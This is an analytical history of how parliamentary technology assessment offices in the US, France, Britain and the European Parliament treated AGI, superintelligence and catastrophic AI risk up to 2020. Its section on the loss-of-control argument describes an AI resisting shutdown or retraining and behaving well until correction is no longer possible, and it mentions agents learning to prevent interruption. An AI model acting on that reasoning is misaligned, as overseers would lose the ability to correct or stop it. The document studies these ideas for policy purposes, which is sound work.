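# How legislative technology assessments treated AGI and catastrophic AI risk

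## What legislative technology assessment does, and what counts as catastrophic AI risk

A legislative technology assessment is a report on the effects of a technology and the policy options it leaves open. A body that serves a parliament writes it, usually at members' request. Several parliaments have a permanent assessment office, and these offices have covered subjects as varied as nuclear fusion and the switch to summer time. Since 2016 they have also written about artificial intelligence, where they have encountered unusual claims that machines may come to match or outdo people at thinking, that people may lose control of them, and that someone may use AI to cause harm on a huge scale.

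### From Washington to the European parliaments

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who heads the German parliament's assessment office, traces the term "technology assessment" to the US Congress of the mid-1960s (*Science Advice to Parliaments*, 2026). Congress was worried that new technologies had unplanned side effects, and that the president's departments knew far more about these technologies than the legislators who approved the money. In a 1972 House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies" (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020).

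The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its basic function was to tell Congress early about the "probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of using a technology. The word "probable" makes this mandate a poor fit for a scenario that many experts think improbable and whose probability nobody can measure, however bad its outcome would be.

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw OTA together with a non-voting director. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. Over two decades OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its critics called it slow, and some called it biased, but their main charge in the debate that ended it was that it duplicated work done elsewhere. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of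 Congress*, the Senate's Republican Policy Committee argued that many of OTA's duties "could probably be picked up by the Congressional Research Service". Congress ended its funding and OTA closed on 29 September 1995, though the statute that created it has not been repealed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, took on part of the work. It began technology assessments in 2002, made them a permanent function in 2008 and formed a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. By then it had published 16 assessments, far fewer than OTA had.

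European parliaments had been watching, and Denmark, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and France founded their own institutions in the 1980s. The French parliament's reason was close to Mosher's. After debates on nuclear, space and cable television programmes, its members concluded that they could not evaluate the government's decisions. The German Bundestag first debated creating an office in 1973 and got one, TAB, in 1990. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) was founded the same year. Its founders included TAB, Britain's POST, France's OPECST and the European Parliament's STOA, and it now has thirteen full and twelve associate members.

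These offices differ in how closely they are tied to politics, which affects what their reports can conclude. Deputies and senators lead OPECST. The Dutch Rathenau Institute belongs to the country's academy of sciences and, according to Grunwald, has a rather loose connection to politics. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs TAB under a five-year contract that guarantees scientific independence, while the Bundestag decides what it studies.

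### How a report comes about

The Bundestag's process for choosing topics shows how much a report's content depends on what was commissioned. About every 18 months, TAB invites all committees and parliamentary groups to propose subjects. It receives between 40 and 50 requests and has capacity for around twelve projects. TAB drafts a programme from the requests, and the responsible committee adopts it by consensus, which prevents the majority from shutting out the minority's requests. Grunwald considers it a strength that this process keeps TAB away from topics in which the Bundestag has little interest. However, it also makes omissions hard to interpret. If an assessment of AI contains nothing about superintelligence, its authors may have thought the subject foolish, or members may have asked about something else.

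Once it has a commission, an office works mostly with other people's knowledge. According to GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), staff discuss the scope with the members who requested the study, do initial research and consult outside experts, whom the National Academies sometimes help to find. They then collect and analyse evidence, draft findings, and ask federal agencies and external experts to comment on the draft. *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, 2025) reports that TAB's project teams also start with intensive research and expert discussions and bring in specialists from several disciplines. A group of members, one from each party, then comments on the report and approves it by consensus.

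Technology assessment involves little laboratory work, and the 1972 act forbade OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities. An office assessing a disputed risk therefore depends on published research and the experts it happens to interview. If both are divided, careful staff will tend to report the disagreement.

Assessments usually produce a set of options. GAO describes its policy options as a menu of actions that policymakers could consider, and states that it does not endorse any particular course. At TAB, staff similarly set out possible paths with their costs, risks and likely conflicts, and elected members choose among them. An office can therefore do its job well without saying which risk matters most.

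According to Jahnel and colleagues, an office's long-term success depends on its credibility, salience and legitimacy. Credibility means meeting scientific standards, which includes treating scientific perspectives in a balanced way and being open about uncertainty, including about plausible future developments. Salience means giving legislators something they can use on topics that matter now or should matter soon. Legitimacy depends on independence from parties and interest groups. A speculative AI risk makes all three harder to achieve because the evidence is thin, the timing is unknown, and some of the most vocal people on either side work for companies with a stake in the answer.

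Parliamentary research services and select committees cover the same subjects as technology assessment offices, but under different rules. A research service, such as the Congressional Research Service or Britain's House of Commons Library, answers members' questions quickly and summarises the state of law and debate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy* contrasted the research service's rapid information with OTA's deeper and more technical analysis. A select committee, made up of members of parliament, takes evidence from witnesses and publishes its own conclusions and recommendations, which are political judgements even when the evidence behind them is good. The distinctions are not always sharp, since OPECST's politicians make it resemble a committee and GAO spends most of its time on audits. Still, a statement about human extinction carries different weight in an assessment,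 a library's neutral summary and a committee's call for action.

### The risks and the argument behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) requires a system to equal or exceed human intelligence in "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than "most" or "all". Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that outperforms people in all or nearly all cognitive tasks. General-purpose AI is a broader, less demanding term for systems that can do many different tasks. It is the subject of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments.

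Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Misuse for mass harm is when a person deliberately uses AI to cause large-scale damage, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and the system may do exactly what its user wants. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or damage, with no agreed threshold. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People often confuse these terms, partly because of a familiar story in which AGI or superintelligence brings about a single decisive event, which none of the definitions requires. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes this story as the conventional picture and traces the idea of dominating machines back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. It also describes an accumulative type of existential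 risk.

According to the basic argument for fearing loss of control, a modern AI system may end up pursuing something a little different from what its engineers wanted, because they mostly shape it through training on data and feedback rather than writing out its goals. If the system can also plan, it is more likely to reach its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, keeps the goal, and has resources such as money or computing power. People who notice the mistake will want to switch it off or retrain it, and either step would prevent it from reaching its goal. So a capable planner has a reason, even without malice, to resist correction or to behave well until correction is no longer possible. If it also out-plans the people trying to correct it, it may succeed.

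One objection to the argument is that great intelligence and a bad goal cannot go together, perhaps because a superintelligent machine would work out what is morally right and act on it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) grants that the argument fails if a strong claim of this sort is true. It replies that we cannot be certain the claim is true, so some probability of catastrophe remains, and that a nonzero probability of something going wrong is what "risk" means. The logic seems right, but it gives a legislature very little, because a great many disasters have a nonzero probability and a committee with a budget has to know roughly how large that probability is.

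*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a stronger case by separating likelihood from severity. An improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if its consequences are bad enough, and many AI researchers think losing control of AI could lead to human extinction. The paper concedes that opinions on the probability vary, and this disagreement is the first difficulty for an assessor.

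### Why such scenarios trouble assessors

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty that predates AI and is now called the Collingridge dilemma. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms will be and must still be able to change the technology. Early on they lack the knowledge. By the time they have it, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct control. Collingridge wrote that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that when the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow (reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

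Technology assessment addresses the first half of that dilemma by identifying a technology's effects sooner. Loss of control makes the second half worse. Correcting problems with cars or plastics late takes a lot of money and political effort, but with a system that resists correction, it might be impossible. If the argument above is sound, waiting for clear evidence is a worse policy here than it was for almost any earlier technology. If it is unsound, acting early means restricting a useful technology without good reason.

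In *If and Then*, a paper on nanotechnology and human enhancement, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that ethicists had become far too ready to act on speculative stories. Someone begins with "if this should become possible", continues with "then we must deal with the consequences now", and ends up treating the possibility as a fact. His sharpest example concerns life extension. Nordmann accepts that if we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But advocates drop the condition and conclude that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder.

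Nordmann's objections apply directly to AI. Ethical concern, he argued, is a scarce resource, and people who use it on incredible futures have less left for technologies that are changing the world now. He also distrusted extrapolation. Patients using a brain–computer interface had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and the draft minutes of a workshop projected that curve to the speed of natural speech by 2020, as if the rate would keep growing like the power of computer chips under Moore's law. He also criticized a passage by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose later work did much to spread the fear of superintelligence. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof, because readers had to take such machines seriously until someone showed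 they were not coming, even though nobody had shown that they were.

He did allow one kind of warning about the future. With global warming, he wrote, politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, and only then looked for ways to slow it. His test was whether present conditions give us reason to believe the "if". The answer can change over time. In 2007, a skeptic could reasonably have judged that human-level AI failed this test, but anyone applying it later has to look at what systems can do by then and how fast they are improving.

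Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied in the same journal in 2008. She argued that keeping ethics away from speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and said ethicists should attend to what is most valuable, even if it is not current or the most likely. She added that ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the harm would be severe enough, so for extreme risks, a rule that admits only "credible" threats may be less cautious than that analysis.

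Nordmann and Roache are partly addressing different questions. Nordmann asks what justifies a belief about the future, while Roache asks what to do when the stakes are high and the belief is weak. Her answer still needs some estimate of the probability, however rough, because multiplying a large harm by an invented probability gives an invented result.

Past speculation about new technologies has had mixed results. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones recall the "grey goo" scenario, in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the world. Eric Drexler, who sketched it in 1986, later complained that the fear was interfering with research. King and colleagues think it probably also drew attention away from the duller but more real problem of toxic nanomaterials. Speculation about genomic medicine was more useful. The Human Genome Project spent five per cent of its budget on ethical,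 legal and social questions, and this work helped to produce guidelines and laws even though the predicted timetable was badly wrong.

Grunwald, who heads an office that has to make these choices, has taken a middle position. In a chapter on the nanoethics dispute, Grunwald argues that speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies if someone clarifies what kind of knowledge it contains, but that the result is exploratory philosophy and never applied ethics. A contributor to the Oxford Martin School's site takes a stricter view, that the more an author has to guess about a technology's features, the more the inquiry should stay theoretical. An office that accepted this view could describe superintelligence to a parliament but could hardly offer the options that parliaments commission.

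Assessment offices do study disasters. TAB's 2011 study of a long, wide-area power failure found that Germany should expect numerous deaths within days, and it prompted a critical review of civil protection. The usual tools of risk analysis are harder to apply to AGI, because much less is known about it than about how grids fail and what a hospital needs.

The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes as a starting point, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An older scheme by Kaplan and Garrick uses a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Both require someone to list what could happen and estimate how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that neither step is possible for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The economist Frank Knight described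 uncertainty in which we can list the events but cannot give them probabilities. With frontier AI, we also cannot conceive of all the relevant events, and a probability measure over an unlisted set of outcomes has no clear meaning, though the paper notes that not every probability theorist accepts the axioms behind this last claim. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds reasons from engineering: general-purpose systems have few provable constraints, they can find and exploit weaknesses by themselves, and their behaviour can change as they learn.

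This argument applies only to definitions of risk that require a numerical probability. The Society for Risk Analysis defines risk as uncertainty about the consequences of an activity and their severity, and under that wording an assessor can describe a risk honestly without giving a probability. The argument is also stronger for some risks than for others. People have carried out cyberattacks and poisonings for a long time, so an office assessing misuse can ask what AI adds to a known danger. Loss of control has no past catastrophes to count, but the office can describe scenarios and look for early signs in existing systems. For superintelligence, it has neither a system to examine nor a record of anything like it.

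### Four ways to treat a risk

An assessment can omit a risk of this kind, set it aside, report it or assess it. The example sentences below are invented, and all concern loss of control.

| Treatment | What the authors do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | They do not mention the risk | "AI may displace clerical workers and reproduce bias in hiring." |
| Set aside | They name the risk and dismiss it | "Machines that escape human control belong in science fiction and need not detain legislators." |
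| Reported | They relay the dispute | "Some researchers fear that people will lose control of advanced AI, while others consider this far-fetched." |
| Assessed | They weigh evidence and reach a judgement | "Models have evaded oversight in laboratory tests, but none yet has the skills to do so for long, so we judge the present risk low and rising." |

An office that examines the evidence has assessed the risk, even if it finds the risk negligible. Endorsing the most alarming view because a famous scientist holds it counts only as reporting. Length does not determine the category either, since ten pages of quotations from both camps can end without a judgement. Silence is the hardest of the four categories to establish because it requires searching the full text for obvious terms ("superintelligence", "existential", "loss of control") and looser equivalents. A report that never uses the term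 "AGI" may still discuss machines that outthink people.

Each report also needs separate verdicts on superintelligence, loss of control and misuse for mass harm, because a single verdict would hide too much. The same report may dismiss superintelligence in a sentence, summarize the disagreement over loss of control, and carefully weigh the evidence on AI and biological weapons.

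## First national assessments of AI, 2016 to 2020

On 29 February 2016 the French Senate's economic affairs committee asked OPECST for a study of artificial intelligence. Two weeks later AlphaGo, a program built by the British company DeepMind, finished a 4–1 win over the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game many people had thought too hard for a machine. OPECST chose two of its members as rapporteurs to investigate and write the report, the conservative deputy Claude de Ganay and the Socialist senator Dominique Gillot. Because of the 2017 elections, they had little more than six months. OPECST unanimously adopted their report on 14 March 2017.

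*Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017) calls for AI that is controlled, useful and demystified, and the rapporteurs took the aim of demystifying it seriously. The government had just cited a poll in which 65 per cent of French respondents worried about AI's development, compared with 36 per cent of Britons and 22 per cent of Americans. The rapporteurs blamed films and alarmist media coverage for much of this fear, which they regarded as an obstacle to research.

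They met people who were worried about AI. At Oxford they met Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, and they visited two centres in Cambridge. In the United States they visited OpenAI, then a young non-profit, and the Future of Life Institute near Boston, which had launched a much-publicised open letter on AI's dangers in January 2015. In California they met Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. They also heard engineers at Google and Facebook, and French researchers such as Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, author of *Le Mythe de la singularité*. They met Cédric Sauviat, president of an association that wants a worldwide legal ban on AI research, and found his case well constructed but his analysis excessive, even unfounded.

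The rapporteurs left out military uses of AI because they expected little access to information and thought the subject belonged largely to international regulation. That also excluded much of what could count as misuse for mass harm. Their section on security deals with smaller cases, such as someone hacking a drone or a self-driving car.

### The singularity in the French report

De Ganay and Gillot define the "singularity" as the passage from weak AI, which performs particular tasks, to strong AI. They never define strong AI precisely, but it has something like human intelligence and, in much of their discussion, consciousness. The more familiar idea of the singularity, runaway self-improvement, appears in a footnote quoting the mathematician Irving John Good. He wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines,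 leading to an "explosion" of intelligence.

The rapporteurs' two main passages on the subject have conflicting headings. One describes the singularity as a possible long-term risk, and the other as a dystopian prophecy that nobody can demonstrate scientifically. The summary reconciles them by time horizon. It states that an imminent superintelligence "relève du fantasme" (belongs to fantasy) and is no risk in the short or medium term, but that the reality of the threat is uncertain in the long term. The rapporteurs also accept that it makes no sense to deny that strong AI is possible.

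The rapporteurs had several reasons for this verdict. Pioneers of AI had made confident predictions and been badly wrong. Herbert Simon forecast in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky expected in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an ordinary person in three to eight years. Current systems were narrow. AlphaGo might be the best Go player ever, but it could not talk or tell a cat from a dog. Specialists were dismissive too, among them Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, who wrote in 2016 that many catastrophe scenarios came from people who did not know the field's limits. The rapporteurs also thought human intelligence could not be reduced to calculation.

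For this last point the rapporteurs relied on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese, and a Chinese speaker outside takes the answers for those of a fluent correspondent. Searle concluded that following rules is not understanding. He may be right, but the answers are still good. The argument for loss of control depends on what a system can do, and a machine that plans well without understanding anything would be just as hard to stop as one that understands everything. So the rapporteurs put a lot of their effort into whether machines can really think, although the risk does not depend on the answer.

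De Ganay and Gillot's point about dates has a similar weakness. If nobody can show when strong AI will arrive, nobody can show that it won't arrive in the medium term, yet they confidently state that it won't. The failed forecasts are better evidence, since they give a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a date. But as de Ganay and Gillot note, AlphaGo had just surprised people who made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be slower.

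The expert testimony was also less one-sided than the verdict. Armstrong warned that strong AI might come sooner than expected, and the rapporteurs quote him without responding to the warning. Although LeCun was impatient with catastrophe scenarios, he had said in his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France that in a few decades, when truly intelligent machines might become feasible, people would have to work out how to align the machines' values with human morality. The rapporteurs quote this too and agree that the question is worth asking now. LeCun and Armstrong seem to have disagreed more about timing than about whether there was a problem.

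The rapporteurs are careless in places. They claim that no serious argument supported the open letter of January 2015, but a research agenda by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark accompanied it and argued for work on how to verify AI systems, secure them and keep them under control, whether or not a reader finds it convincing. The rapporteurs also name the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the main propagator of "this existential risk", although he looks forward to the singularity and they call him, a few pages later, the chief prophet of transhumanism, the movement to improve human nature through technology. They also describe Russell as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he did not run.

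The rapporteurs also wondered whether the growing number of AI ethics initiatives funded by technology companies and Elon Musk were meant to distract from more immediate problems, such as the use of personal data. They left the question open and gave the founders the benefit of the doubt, but they thought the initiatives gave too much attention to the idea of a strong AI that could dominate humanity or wipe it out.

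In this report's terms, de Ganay and Gillot set superintelligence aside. They gave it more than a one-line dismissal, and their near-term judgement was reasonable for 2017, but their strongest philosophical argument does not support that judgement.

### Loss of control as an engineering problem

In their pages on security and robustness, de Ganay and Gillot discuss loss of control separately and much more calmly, without assuming that AI is conscious. They describe a study by Thierry Berthier, Ganascia and Olivier Kempf of a hypothetical military crisis caused by AI systems drifting from their purpose. The researchers assumed that the AI had no will to harm and no understanding of its own activity, and they considered only capabilities that existed or were in development. In their scenario, a series of human choices and automatic mechanisms, each harmless alone, could become dangerous when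 linked.

The rapporteurs also cite Google's 2016 work on agents that might learn to prevent people from interrupting them, which prompted the idea of a "red button". This is close to the central worry that Bostrom and Russell had been describing, though the rapporteurs do not connect the two. It also led to a recommendation in their second proposal, which calls for safe, transparent and fair algorithms, for real or virtual "red buttons" that can deactivate any AI system or robot in an emergency.

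The rapporteurs recognized that stopping a system abruptly can have grave and unforeseen consequences, so an operator may have to choose quickly between the harm of a malfunction and the harm of a shutdown. The roboticist Raja Chatila told them that by the time someone needs a stop button it is already too late, and that people should watch a system constantly for early signs of deviation. He gave a large city's power supply as an example of what such systems might one day run. The rapporteurs admitted that their aims might prove unattainable.

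The OPECST report identifies loss of control as a risk and proposes a remedy, but it does not estimate how likely this is or how bad it could be. The rest of its fifteen proposals include avoiding heavy legal constraints on research, training students in AI ethics, creating a national ethics institute, supporting European companies, and being vigilant about spectacular and alarmist uses of the concept of AI. OPECST members presented the office's next general report on AI, examined in 2024, as an extension of this one.

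### The American forum

On 6 and 7 July 2017, GAO brought together 21 experts from industry, government, universities and non-profit organisations, chosen with help from the National Academies. Each gave at least one presentation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), addressed to the House science committee, summarises what they said and adds material from interviews and published research. The participants and two outside experts, one on the technology and one on its economics, commented on a draft. GAO notes that the opinions in the report do not necessarily represent those of all the participants or of GAO.

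GAO had also set most of the agenda before the participants met. It chose four sectors (cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services) and sent them a profile of each. GAO rightly called all four "high-consequence", but the consequences are the kind that crash investigators, judges and bank regulators deal with.

GAO defines general AI as AI that is as intelligent as a person, "or beyond", in every kind of situation that people deal with, and contrasts it with narrow AI, which performs specific tasks. The definition therefore covers superintelligence, though it doesn't use the word. GAO's two examples are fictional: Lieutenant Commander Data from *Star Trek* and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL kills most of its crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, and is probably the best-known depiction of loss of control in cinema, but GAO uses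 it only to illustrate general intelligence.

GAO reports that "some observers" think general AI is unlikely for decades. It makes this point twice without naming the observers, then discusses what policymakers might do in the interim.

For the future of AI, GAO borrowed a scheme from John Launchbury of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who divided the field into three waves:

| Wave | How it works | GAO's example |
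|---|---|---|
| First | Experts write down rules and the computer applies them | Tax-preparation software |
| Second | The system infers patterns from data, with little reasoning and no sense of context | Voice assistants, self-driving vehicles |
| Third | Combines the strengths of both, adapts to context and can explain its decisions | A ship that crosses the sea for months without human intervention |

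Under this scheme, AI was just entering its third wave. The scheme helps explain why machine learning differs from older software, but it makes the future look reassuring almost by definition, because the more advanced system is also the one that can explain itself. It does not account for systems that become more capable while remaining opaque, or whose goals differ from those of their users.

GAO's summary, introduction and account of how AI evolved do not contain the words "superintelligence", "existential", "catastrophic" or "loss of control". The challenges listed there are data, computing power, skilled staff, the adequacy of laws, civil liberties and ethics. Under cybersecurity, GAO mentions attackers who manipulate AI systems and the need to counter AI-based attacks, but does not ask how large the damage might be. "Acceptable risk", one of its four policy issues, concerns whether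 an AI system should have to do as well as a human or be free of error.

These opening parts barely mention general AI and do not mention loss of control, mostly because of their near-term scope. The forum's message, which GAO repeated in testimony to Congress in June 2018, was that AI would have far-reaching effects even if its capabilities stopped advancing that day. This was true, and useful to legislators who might have been waiting for the technology to mature, but it directed their attention to the scenario in which extreme risks matter least. Tim Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, took a similar view in a GAO podcast about the report, where he recommended being "concerned but not overly concerned" about the issues. GAO took up more capable systems only in its later assessments of generative AI.

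### A Swiss study and a British committee

TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, published its first large study of AI in 2020. *Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden* ("When algorithms decide for us"), by Markus Christen, Clemens Mader and colleagues, covers work, education, consumption, the media and public administration. In each field, the typical problem is a decision that software makes or prepares about a particular person, who may not know how it was reached or how to challenge it. Given this focus, the study probably doesn't discuss superintelligence or machines that escape control, though it may briefly dismiss the idea in its introduction. Confirming this would require searching the German text for terms such as "Superintelligenz", "starke KI" (strong AI) and "Kontrollverlust" (loss of control).

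In *AI in the UK* (April 2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the British government's definition of AI as technologies that perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as visual perception, speech recognition and translation. It added that AI systems at the time could usually learn or adapt.

The committee considered superintelligent machines and a world without work. It concluded that many of the hopes and fears about AI were out of proportion to reality, and that the real opportunities and risks were more mundane but still pressing. It therefore set superintelligence aside, though in milder terms than the French rapporteurs had used. The peers took misuse more seriously. They asked the government to take note of AI's risks for cybersecurity as well as its benefits, and one of the five principles they proposed for an AI code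 was that AI should have no autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

The two clear judgements on superintelligence came from politicians, probably because De Ganay, Gillot and the peers were free to say what they thought. GAO's staff, who do not endorse particular policies, attributed the only relevant judgement in their assessment to unnamed observers.

### What AI researchers expected

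All three bodies relied on the idea that informed people considered general AI remote or the fear of it exaggerated. Such people had already been surveyed. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They received 170 replies from about 550 invitations. The median estimates were a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Among respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors, the median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2050.

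Müller and Bostrom also asked how such machines would affect humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent probability to an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe. The most cited authors gave 8 per cent. Two of the four groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI and probably took the subject more seriously than most engineers did, which may have raised the overall average. The most cited authors' figure is also uncertain, because only 29 of the hundred answered.

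Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues (2017) released a broader survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, in May of that year, too late for OPECST but before GAO's forum met. They contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, about a fifth. The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, and a 10 per cent chance within nine. When the researchers were asked instead when every occupation would be automated, which should be nearly the same question, the 50 per cent date moved out to about 120 years, so the forecasts deserve little trust as dates.

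"Decades away" fairly summarised what the typical researcher believed, and the French, American and British texts were right not to treat superintelligence as imminent. But the typical estimate does not reflect the chance that it arrives early or the damage it could do. The median respondent to the survey by Grace and her colleagues put the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. Nobody can check that number, and respondents may have chosen it because it sounded small. Still, they were machine-learning researchers, the specialists whose authority the French rapporteurs had invoked. Among them, 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and 12 per cent wanted less.

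## The European Parliament asks whether to fear AI, 2017 to 2020

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted recommendations on civil law rules for robots. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member of the liberal group, suspected that many colleagues were hearing phrases like "electronic personality" for the first time. She sat on the panel of STOA, the Parliament's technology assessment body, and asked it to hold a debate on whether people could trust AI to benefit society. STOA put the question of whether to fear AI in the title of an event, whereas OPECST had just tried to demystify AI and GAO had limited itself to four sectors.

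The workshop, "Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?", took place in Brussels on 19 October 2017. The programme leaned towards optimism. European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) announced that Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for arguing that human life is getting better, would introduce "rational optimism" and answer the first question. Four panellists would then respond: Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London; Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden; and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz.

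Pinker's lecture used long-run measures of wellbeing to argue that humanity is making progress, according to STOA's own account of the day, *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017). He gave his views on AI in the debate. In *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, Häggström (2017) lists four reasons Pinker gave for not worrying publicly about extinction through superintelligent AI. Häggström was arguing the other side, so Pinker may have put his reasons differently.

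Pinker said that the public already has nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that one more global threat might make people give up. He pointed out that the millennium bug had caused no catastrophe, and suggested that people who talk about AI risk may be competing for status and grants. He asked why anyone would program a machine with bad goals. He also thought the disaster stories gave machines a typically male psychology, when machines might just as well turn out compassionate.

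The worry about overloading the public resembles Nordmann's complaint that ethical concern is scarce. It is somewhat persuasive if the risk is imaginary, but, as Häggström replied, the worry cannot help anyone find out whether it is. The millennium bug is a poor precedent, since programmers spent years fixing the code beforehand. Pinker's question about bad goals is more serious, and Häggström answered it at length in writing.

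On 26 March 2018 STOA published essays by the four panellists, though not by Pinker, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). The catalogue entry calls them "four opinion pieces". The Spanish edition, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), carries the usual notice that the authors alone are responsible for what they write. Häggström's essay usefully divides the dispute into two questions, first whether anyone will ever build superintelligence and then what it would be inclined to do. In Brussels Bentley had contested the first point and Pinker the second.

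### Whether general AI will come

Bentley opens by complaining that debates about AI seldom include the people who build it. He divides AI into fact, which consists of specialised programs such as voice assistants and fraud detectors, and fiction, which is superintelligence. He compares the specialised programs to the gears and springs in a machine, where a broken gear can stop the machine but can't become a killer robot. He sets out three "laws of AI", each meant to counter what he considers a myth.

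According to Bentley's first law, intelligence grows only when problems demand it. Most organisms never evolved a complex brain because they did not need one. Similarly, a program that reads number plates will not become more intelligent unless someone gives it new and harder problems and rewards it for solving them. Bentley therefore expects that no AI will improve itself beyond human control.

The second law is that intelligence needs the right structure. A trillion simulated neurons will not outthink the hundred billion in a human brain unless they are organised properly. Bentley cites David Wolpert and William Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no algorithm beats all others on all problems, and infers that each new kind of problem needs its own algorithm. He also observes that no existing AI could use one method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game,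 wash dishes and plan investments.

Under the third law, an intelligent system must be tested exhaustively. A system that sorts objects by one feature with ten possible values has ten cases to get right. With a hundred such features, it has 10<sup>100</sup>. Any small change to the design can destroy an ability the system already had, so testing has to start again. Bentley thinks that the amount of testing may grow exponentially, and that making an intelligent system more intelligent becomes increasingly hard, much as accelerating does near the speed of light.

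Bentley's first law is easy to accept but does little to support his argument. Developers deliberately set their systems harder problems and reward success on a large scale, so the law describes how AI improves without placing any limit on it.

His use of the theorem fails for a different reason. It concerns performance averaged over every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern to find. Häggström called the theorem a triviality in a review of the collection on his blog, *A spectacularly uneven AI report* (2018), because the actual world has structure that a good method can exploit. A human being drives, washes dishes and plans investments with one brain. Bentley replies in the essay that a brain contains many specialised structures, but software can contain many as well.

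Much of the progress since 2018 has come from training similar neural networks with far more data and computing power. By 2026 a single model could write software, translate, interpret images and solve difficult mathematical problems. Progress on physical tasks such as washing dishes has been slower. Bentley described the systems of his day fairly, but he was wrong to treat their narrowness as permanent.

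In his argument about testing, Bentley confuses how capable a system can become with how far anyone can trust it. Häggström points out that every engineering project relies on partial testing, and invites Bentley to calculate how many cases the developers of Microsoft Word would have had to test to cover them all. Bentley assumes that developers will wait for thorough testing. He quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who found it hard to see why anyone would install such systems on a large scale without a lot of testing. Yet Brundage and Metzinger both warn, in the same collection, that competition tempts developers to neglect safety. If they are right, Bentley's point that nobody can test everything, which has aged better than the rest of his essay, is a reason to worry.

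Bentley could not justify his certainty. At the workshop he said of superintelligent AI, "It's entirely irrational to even conceive that it will emerge." In the essay he recalls that Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computing, expected in 1961 to see something close to the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. Bentley predicts that the 45-year estimate in the survey by Grace and her colleagues will be just as inaccurate. He writes that "We are terrible at predicting the future", but seems not to notice that this also applies to his own forecast.

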